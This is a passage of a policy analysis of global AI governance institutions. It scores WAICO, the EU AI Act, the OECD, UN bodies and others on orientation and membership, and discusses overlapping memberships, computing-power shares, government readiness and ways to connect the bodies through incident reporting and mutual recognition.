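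A positive score means a text leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative score means it leans towards rights and safety. Membership scores range from 0 for a small club to 1 for a body open to every state. Scores for emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries range from 0 to 2.

| Institution or text | Entry rule | Orientation | Breadth | Rich–poor gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
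| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| BRICS statement | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 |
| China's 2023 initiative | Open to all | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 |
| African Union strategy | Region | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Open to all | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| UN dialogue and panel | Open to all | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| ASEAN guide | Region | 0.0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Seoul summit | Club | −0.5 | 0.55 | 1 |
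| Bletchley summit | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| OECD Principles | Capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| International Network | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Council of Europe treaty | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| EU AI Act | Region | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

WAICO's agreement, which was not yet public in June, would score about the same as the Chinese statements that the researchers used. It gets one point each for development and openness, because its purposes include narrowing the gap between countries and creating an open environment for AI. SESEC reports that WAICO also undertakes to respect national sovereignty, which adds a third point. The purposes and functions that Magliveras describes do not include human rights, so the score for rights is 0. Safety is one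 of four purposes, so 0.5 or 1 is subtracted for it. The total is +2.5 or +2.0, compared with +2.0 for the Chinese statements in June.

WAICO's score for formal structure would rise far more, from 1 out of 5 to at least 4, which is the Global Partnership's score. The agreement serves as a charter and provides for a secretariat, voting rules and a defined membership.

Guey and colleagues conclude that AI governance is gaining a second pole. The Western bodies restrict membership and lean towards rights and safety. Only WAICO and the Chinese initiative that preceded it combine universal membership with a strong lean towards sovereignty and development. The UN bodies are also open to all countries but fall closer to the middle. WAICO could compete with the Western bodies or complement the UN, but the researchers think its most likely role is to help developing countries agree on common positions.

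### How reliable are the scores?

Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the fifth at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. China proposed WAICO, and Brazil has since signed the agreement. The researchers declare no competing interests, and they published all their scores and data so that others can challenge them. They rate WAICO among the least developed of the fifteen institutions.

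A bigger problem is that the scores were not tested for inter-coder reliability, meaning whether other people who read the same texts would give the same scores. UNESCO's Recommendation, which is open to all, scored +1.0. If another reader gave it half a point more on a single principle, it would be level with China's 2023 initiative, and Chinese projects would no longer be the only ones in that position.

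The index is also lopsided, because it adds three principles and subtracts two. A text that gave full weight to all five would score +1.0, which looks like a lean towards development. A score of 0 is ambiguous, because the UN bodies get it by combining development with human rights, but a text that ignored all five principles would get it too. The EU AI Act's −2.0 is the lowest possible score, and a text can only get it with 0 for sovereignty, development and openness. The 0 for openness is harsh if openness includes open-source software, since the Act places lighter duties on many open-source models.

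The four bodies that screen for shared values average −1.25, and the four that are open to all average +1.125. Part of this gap comes from two of the open bodies, WAICO and the Chinese initiative it grew out of, which are hardly independent cases. Without them, the average for open bodies falls to +0.5 and is based on only UNESCO and the UN.

Across all fifteen cases, the correlation between breadth and orientation also falls when the two Chinese ones are excluded, from about 0.51 to 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neither figure is precise with so few cases. The evidence that open bodies in general favour sovereignty and development is weak, and much of it comes from China's own proposals.

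The method also explains part of the pattern among the Western bodies. A group that admits only states committed to human rights will mention human rights in its founding text. The same commitment affects both its entry rule and its orientation score, so a link between the two is unsurprising.

The finding on development is more robust. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies got the top score for closing the gap between rich and poor countries, while six of the other seven did. The pattern holds without the Chinese cases, since four of the remaining five bodies got the top score. BRICS is a club and the African Union is a regional body, so in this set, who leads an institution predicts its interest in development better than whether it is open to all countries.

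However, the index does not distinguish between kinds of work, so it is little help in finding a body that deals with frontier risk. The OECD Principles and the International Network both score −1.0, although the OECD advises governments on all kinds of AI and the Network's members work out how to test advanced models. "Safety" can mean the general aim of making software reliable, or a test of whether a model will help someone commit fraud.

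### A hundred other bodies

Guey and colleagues picked prominent examples from the Western, UN, regional and Chinese-led blocs, so their sample was likely to show separate blocs. They concluded that the ITU, the G20, the Global Digital Compact and the development banks would not fill the supposedly empty position, reasoning that these are technical agencies within the UN system and would score near the middle. This is a fair answer for the ITU but a poor one for the G20, which is not part of the UN.

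Two other gaps matter more. The study omits Pax Silica, which was founded six months earlier. Pax Silica is American-led, but it concerns supply chains and has partners that are not democracies, so it would not fit well among the bodies that screen for values and promote rights. The study also stops at the second AI summit. The declaration from the fourth, in New Delhi, would probably score above 0 because it mentions national sovereignty but not risk. That would move the summit series, which began with a warning at Bletchley, across the middle of the scale.

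*The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg, 2025) is a much larger survey, covering more than a hundred institutions. As Guey and colleagues summarize it, the survey found no hierarchy, a concentration of institutions in Europe and only a weak division of labour. It ended before the newest bodies appeared and examined how institutions relate to one another, not what they value, so it neither confirms nor refutes the idea of two poles. Scoring all its institutions for orientation would test that idea better than adding a few more well-known ones to the fifteen.

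The weak division of labour is clear from the two big scientific reports on AI, one from the UN panel and one that grew out of the summits. Participants in a July 2026 expert discussion, summarized by Tanner and colleagues, noted that both reports cover job losses, biological risks and threats to personal autonomy, and thought this overlap had helped different forums to converge. Duplication takes up experts' time, but a government that distrusts one report can compare it with the other.

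*The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) describes the arrangements as new and partly overlapping. It includes private actors among those behind them, and tables of member states leave these actors out. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) had already urged researchers to study what companies and other private groups want from global institutions.

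The AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU helped launch on 2 July 2026, does not fit any of the usual entry rules because its members include both national leaders and company executives. Among its roughly 44 members are heads of state or government from Rwanda, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Togo, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

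### The African Union and ASEAN texts

Developing countries had regional texts on AI before WAICO existed. In July 2024, the African Union, which has 55 member states, adopted its Continental AI Strategy, a non-binding guide for governments. The strategy promotes AI for farming, health care and education, and calls for African data, skills and computing infrastructure.

ASEAN published its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024 and later extended it to generative AI. The guide gives organizations voluntary advice on matters such as transparency, security and human oversight. It is closer to the OECD Principles than to the African strategy, which helps explain its lower score for development.

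Together with the EU AI Act, these texts span most of the index, with scores of −2.0 for the EU, 0.0 for ASEAN and +1.5 for the African Union. Admitting members by region therefore does not predict what a body will favour. Countries in the same region also join different institutions. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members have signed WAICO's agreement, while Singapore has not and belongs to the Global Partnership, the International Network and Pax Silica.

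### Three predictions about WAICO

Guey and colleagues made three predictions that can now be checked against the public record. They expected that WAICO's members would be mostly developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies, that joining would carry no political or values-based condition, and that there would be little overlap with the Global Partnership.

The membership is much as predicted. Of the 37 members that SESEC names, none belongs to the OECD or the G7, and only five belong to the Global Partnership or the International Network or have signed the European treaty. But the prediction was cautious, because reports of the invited countries' regions were already circulating in June.

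These countries had reason to want a body of their own. According to ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024), a 2024 UN report found that only seven states had adopted all the existing documents on AI governance. Most states that had adopted any of them were developed Western countries.

The agreement also has no values test, as they predicted. The Council could still reject a country for political reasons, and how it decides in practice will become clear only after the agreement enters into force and the Council starts voting on applications.

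WAICO's overlap with the Global Partnership is also small, with only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belonging to both. The Partnership has 46 member countries, so if membership of the two bodies were unrelated, about nine of WAICO's 37 members would also belong to it.

Guey and colleagues attributed the expected gap to self-selection, since WAICO excludes nobody. That explanation works for the 43 countries in the Partnership that have not signed WAICO's agreement, because they were free to ask to join. It is less convincing for the 34 WAICO members outside the Partnership, which would have to meet the Partnership's human-rights condition and get the consent of every existing member. Cuba and Iran, for example, would be unlikely to get the United States' consent.

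All three predictions therefore held, but they concern only who would join and on what terms. For a second pole to exist, members must also act together, for example by defending the same position at the UN or adopting the same standards, and it is too early to tell whether WAICO's members will.

### Countries in more than one camp

Six of the 37 WAICO members also take part in one of four bodies that the United States or Europe leads or helped to found.

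| WAICO member | Also takes part in | What the other body asks |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Senegal, Serbia | Global Partnership on AI | Support for its values, and yearly dues |
| Kenya | International Network | Cooperation on testing, with no formal duties |
| Georgia | Council of Europe treaty, signed but not ratified | Human-rights duties, if it ratifies and the treaty enters into force |
| Kazakhstan | Pax Silica | Non-binding support for supply-chain cooperation |

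Georgia is the most surprising case because it has signed both new AI treaties, WAICO's agreement and the European treaty. Guey and colleagues place WAICO and the European treaty 3.5 points apart on a scale from −2 to +3. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) that Georgia's ambassador in Beijing signed WAICO's agreement on 31 July 2026.

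The European treaty and the WAICO agreement are legally compatible. If Georgia ratified both and its police bought a facial-recognition system from a Chinese company they found through WAICO, the European treaty's duties would apply just as they would to a French system. Nothing in the functions Magliveras describes would require Georgia to ignore those duties.

Kazakhstan moved fastest, joining Pax Silica and signing WAICO's agreement three weeks later. Between the two, it also appeared on the ITU's new commission. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister, who is also its minister for AI, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, so taking part in all three was presumably deliberate policy. Kazakhstan borders both China and Russia and has good reason to keep several partners.

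Serbia belongs to the Council of Europe, so it could sign the Council's AI treaty without an invitation, but it has not. It has instead joined the Global Partnership and WAICO, neither of which would give it legal duties on human rights.

The other 31 WAICO members take part in none of the four bodies, which gives some support to the idea of two camps, but most countries are in neither camp. The Global Partnership and WAICO together have 80 members, counting Brazil, Senegal and Serbia once and using SESEC's list. That leaves 113 of the UN's 193 members in neither, among them Bangladesh, Egypt, Nigeria and Thailand. Of those 113, 102 have not signed the European treaty either.

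China and the United States, the two leading powers, also meet in many forums, and neither government treats meeting the other as changing sides. Both belong to the UN, the G20, SC 42 and APEC, and they have their own dialogue on AI. APEC's ministers for digital policy and AI were due to meet in Shanghai a week after the WAICO ceremony.

Most of these institutions ask for little of the loyalty that a camp usually expects from its members. Kenya can test models with Britain and send officials to China for training without breaking a promise to either. Pax Silica is the exception, because the State Department's draft letter would make its partners choose sides. If the department enforced that rule and Kazakhstan left WAICO, the table would have five countries instead of six. The other five are not known to have joined Pax Silica, so they would have no membership to lose.

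## What the differences mean for governing AI worldwide

Many governments belong to several AI institutions at once. Scholars have disagreed about whether this is good since before most of these institutions existed.

### One body or many

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, look for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. They treat centralization as a matter of degree. Trade is fairly centralized under the World Trade Organization, while hundreds of separate treaties deal with the environment.

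A central body has more power than several separate ones. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with the rules of the WTO, the central body for trade. A central body is also cheaper to run and to attend, which matters most to poor countries, and it doesn't have to compete with similar bodies for scarce experts.

But large bodies are slow to reach agreement. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut. A central body is also more fragile than a group of separate ones, because lobbyists need to capture only one institution and a single failure affects everything it does.

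Cihon and colleagues thought forum shopping, or moving an issue to whichever body suits a government best, could do good or harm. They concluded that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". For now, they recommended monitoring whether existing bodies conflict, coordinate and fill gaps.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) questions the terms of the debate by arguing that advanced AI is two subjects. In its account, standards bodies, regulators and company boards have overlapping roles in governing commercial AI, while rivalry between blocs shapes strategic AI development. If so, a network of institutions might suit commercial AI but do little to govern strategic AI. The two are hard to separate, though, because one general-purpose model can serve both. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense clashed publicly over military uses of Claude.

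*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) favours many connected bodies, citing Elinor Ostrom's studies of how overlapping groups manage water and fisheries. The comparison is limited because governments can't see one another's training runs the way fishers can often see one another's boats.

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, reviews a 2025 book by Maas and doubts that institutional design is the main problem. Maas often writes about what "we" should do, but governments and AI companies have different kinds of power and little incentive to use it for a common purpose. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls that governments discussing the matter in 2024 had no interest in an ambitious institution and no money for one. A central body without the support of the leading states and companies would have the same weakness as existing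 bodies.

### Four claims against the events of 2025 and 2026

China and the United States have both engaged in forum shopping, choosing to cooperate through the institutions that suit them. China proposed WAICO outside the UN in July 2025, and the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel while building Pax Silica. This has done limited damage so far, because neither government escaped a binding rule by doing it. WAICO's founding agreement also endorses the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The danger will be greater if an institution tries to adopt demanding rules, because governments could then threaten to cooperate through a different one.

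The calendar in Tanner and colleagues shows that duplicated effort is already a problem. Between 15 June and 25 July 2026, the G7 met in Évian, Pax Silica's partners met in Washington, and China hosted its AI conference and the APEC meetings in Shanghai. In between, the UN dialogue, the ITU's AI summit and a UN forum on the information society overlapped in Geneva in one week. Kenya had reasons to send people to Évian, Geneva and Shanghai, and to the International Network's July meeting in Seoul. A ministry with three AI specialists could hardly prepare for all of these.

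Those who favor having many bodies hope that governments will experiment and copy what works. The OECD, for example, learned from its first round of Hiroshima reports and simplified the questionnaire. But the UN panel found that hardly anyone measures the real-world effects of AI governance instruments. Without those measurements, governments can't tell which experiments are worth copying.

The change in American policy in 2025 tested the claim about resilience. The International Network continued under British coordination, the OECD kept collecting company reports, and the UN panel published its findings despite American opposition. A single organization that depended on American money might have stopped work.

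The summits dropped their work on thresholds for severe risks after Seoul, and no worldwide body has taken it over. Having many institutions did more to keep the institutions going than to continue their most difficult work.

### How much computing power each membership reaches

For frontier AI, which states belong to an institution matters more than how many do. According to the UN panel, the United States hosts about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and China hosts 15%, so a body that includes both covers at least 90% of that computing power.

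| Body | United States | China | Minimum share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN dialogue and panel | Yes | Yes | 90% |
| ISO/IEC committee SC 42 | Yes | Yes | 90% |
| US–China dialogue | Yes | Yes | 90% |
| International Network | Yes | No | 75% |
| Pax Silica | Yes | No | 75% |
| Global Partnership on AI | Yes | No | 75% |
| WAICO | No | Yes | 15% |
| EU AI Act | No | No | 0% |

The true shares could be up to ten percentage points higher, depending on how much of the remaining computing power the other members hold. WAICO has nearly four times as many members as the International Network, but its minimum share of computing power is a fifth as large. The US–China dialogue includes two governments, and its share is as large as the UN's minimum.

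The percentages come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and describe March 2025. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's, so adding one large system could change the distribution. The researchers checked the country shares against other data and consider them broadly representative, but were unsure whether China's apparent rise to about 40% in early 2022 was real. The performance of the leading systems was also growing 2.5-fold a year, so the shares may have changed since.

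A country's share of computing power includes chips that foreign companies control. Chips that a Chinese company owns or rents in Malaysia, for example, count towards Malaysia's share. Companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the dataset by 2025, up from less than 40% in 2019. Governments can restrict chip sales, but Chesterman points out that companies make many of the decisions about what to build and when to release it.

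The count also does not show where people use models after training. Once a developer in China releases an open-weight model, people can run copies in countries that belong to none of these bodies.

Membership also creates few obligations. The International Network's 75% share depends entirely on the United States, which was not listed among the participants in the last two joint tests. If the table counted only states with legal duties on AI in force under one of these arrangements, the guaranteed share would be zero, because only the EU AI Act imposes such duties. Zero would be too low, however, since American developers must follow the Act when they sell in Europe.

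### The functions that lag

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses whether governments in 24 countries are ready to act, which the computing figures cannot show. The Conference is a Beijing-based organization that grew out of a Chinese internet summit. Researchers from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge led the project, and a writing group from Chinese institutions drafted the text. Contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, the British Standards Institution and the safety organization SaferAI.

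The researchers asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They grouped the answers into 22 indicators and rated each country on every indicator, from S (the highest tier) to D. Each tier has required conditions, so a country cannot make up for missing one by meeting easier ones. To reach the top tier on standards, for example, a country needs national AI standards, full participation in SC 42, a certification or testing scheme, recent updates and a public plan.

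The researchers describe the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". They used public information up to 31 August 2026 and did not calculate overall scores or rankings.

| Function | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Taking part in international bodies | More than half |
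| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Under 40% |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controlling how AI is deployed | About a fifth |

More governments are therefore ready to attend meetings than to warn one another. The international bodies compared earlier also provide for meetings more often than for warnings. Only the EU has a working duty to report serious AI incidents, and the US–China channel still has no agreed definition of one.

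The assessment probably misses some cooperation, because security agencies rarely publish the warnings they exchange. A "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so the method favours governments that publish a lot. The sample also tilts towards rich countries, with 13 of the 24 classed as high-income. Only six are on the list of WAICO's first 37 members, so the sample provides little evidence about readiness in countries such as Lesotho or Laos.

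### Breadth, demands and sovereignty

Broad membership, demanding rules and intact sovereignty are hard to combine. The UN dialogue has broad membership and leaves states' sovereignty intact, but it imposes almost no obligations on them. The EU has demanding rules, but only 27 states have been willing to pool sovereignty to get them. The proposed treaty to halt frontier training would eventually bind all states to strict limits, but two of them could change those limits for everyone.

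Cihon and colleagues describe a dilemma between breadth and depth. A central body would have to "restrict membership to have teeth, or lose its teeth to have wide participation". Their example is the Paris Agreement on climate change. Negotiators kept its legal obligations light so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States has since left the agreement twice.

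The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is evidence that this trade-off does not always hold. It requires governments to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, every UN member has ratified it, and its parties have ended nearly all production of the chemicals it first covered. Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

The Montreal Protocol began with limited membership and modest rules. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the first text, which required them only to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals. The parties tightened the limits as evidence and substitutes improved. They also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the protocol, which made staying out expensive. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to cover their costs. China and India joined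 only after the parties agreed to create the fund.

Members gave up some legal sovereignty. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the parties can vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list, if majorities of both richer and developing countries agree. The decision then binds all parties, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires a new round of ratification. A government can leave with a year's notice once it has been bound for four years.

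The trade-off therefore usually holds, but governments can weaken it with money, trade measures and a narrow transfer of authority. In the ozone case, though, the incentives to cooperate were unusually strong. A few companies made most CFCs and could sell substitutes. American officials expected the health benefits of a phase-out to be far greater than its cost, and no country gained a military advantage by making more CFCs.

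As in the ozone case, AI has few important suppliers, especially of advanced chips. But a government that gives up a more capable model has no substitute that would serve its army or economy equally well. The ozone example is therefore more encouraging for agreements where members lose little by complying, such as common incident reports, than for a limit on training.

Narrow agreements can encourage harms they don't cover. The Montreal Protocol encouraged a switch to chemicals called HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. The parties did not agree to reduce them until 2016. A limit on training compute could similarly push developers towards methods that are harder for inspectors to detect.

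### Access before restraint

Governments' priorities in the UN consultations suggested that many would rather start with access to AI. The published results do not separate rich governments from poor ones, but the case for starting with access is easiest to make for countries without a frontier developer.

A country with no frontier training to restrain could lose from an agreement that limits chips or models. The limits might preserve the American and Chinese lead and make the technology scarcer for everyone else. Delay would also hold back useful applications. The UN panel reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and that early treatment saved thousands of patients from blindness. The programme depended on clinics that could follow up each result, so these countries need staff and equipment as well as models.

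The main objection is that these countries also suffer when AI goes wrong. Safeguards designed around English may miss a scam that uses mobile money and a local East African language. A government that puts access first could import such problems faster than it can deal with them.

But this is a reason to fund testing along with access, and does little to justify making poor countries wait. Chesterman notes that criminals and other bad actors can move or hide their location, so rules work well only if they reach every country. Rich states therefore have a selfish reason to pay for testing and access in poor ones.

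As with the ozone fund, richer states could pay for computing time and local testers, and in return recipients could agree to report incidents and test AI systems before using them in hospitals or courts. No existing AI institution offers such an exchange.

### Ways to connect the bodies

Some researchers think a major new treaty is out of reach for now. *International Agreements on AI Safety* explains that they would instead strengthen existing institutions, let different states join different ones, and use non-binding agreements as a step toward stronger rules. This approach requires better connections between the institutions.

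Sharing scientific findings is the easiest way for these institutions to start cooperating. Yoshua Bengio is already involved in both the summits' safety report and the UN panel. The two groups could agree on definitions and keep a single record of incidents while still reaching separate conclusions. WAICO and the G7 could then base their discussions on the same evidence. This would prevent some disputes about facts, but a government may still choose to take part in an AI race it knows is dangerous.

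A second possibility is mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's test results. The World Internet Conference proposes starting with shared methods and joint tests and exploring recognition later. That order makes sense because the International Network's joint tests showed that it is still hard to grade results consistently.

Recognition is also political, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* suggests that countries skilled at arranging it could gain disproportionate influence over AI governance. SC 42 would be a reasonable place to agree on the method, since American and Chinese experts both work there and neither country has a veto. Tests of translation or fraud would be easier to share than tests involving biological weapons, because the questions in those tests may be dangerous.

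Incident reporting across the two camps would fill the clearest gap. The World Internet Conference suggests a common form that records what happened, which systems were involved, and the type and severity of harm. Governments would also need contact points, response deadlines and rules on confidentiality. They could practise together, as countries did in April 2026 when the World Health Organization simulated a major disease outbreak.

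Suppose officials in Singapore discover that attackers can take over an AI agent that Vietnamese banks also use. Singapore belongs to the International Network and Pax Silica, and Vietnam has signed WAICO's agreement. With a common reporting form and a contact in Hanoi, Singapore could send a warning the same day, without either government having to change its view of sovereignty. Asia-Pacific computer emergency teams, including China's and Japan's, already cooperate through a network called APCERT, which might be able to carry such warnings.

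Governments would still hide some embarrassing accidents, and other attackers could learn from a careless warning how to exploit the flaw. Officials would also not learn of many incidents unless companies had to report them. Even so, poorer countries would benefit from the start.

The last option is an agreement among a few states that later opens to all. The tariff agreement of 1947 began this way, but took almost half a century to grow into the WTO. Latecomers may inherit rules they had no part in writing, as governments that joined the Hiroshima Process's Friends Group did. The founders could reduce this risk by admitting any state that accepts the duties and by promising a review in which new members vote. They should avoid the Council of Europe's rule that lets a single party block an outsider from joining.

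Starting with a few countries suits limits on training frontier AI models, which mainly concern the United States and China. Incident reporting can start with many countries, since each new participant adds information. Chesterman gives human rights as an example of starting with many, because governments deliberately sought broad participation before demanding obligations.

He also argues that major changes to world institutions have needed a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the IAEA was created partly because of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If AI governance follows the same pattern, governments may have very little time to negotiate after a serious accident. They would do better if they already had a draft agreement and tested contact lines.
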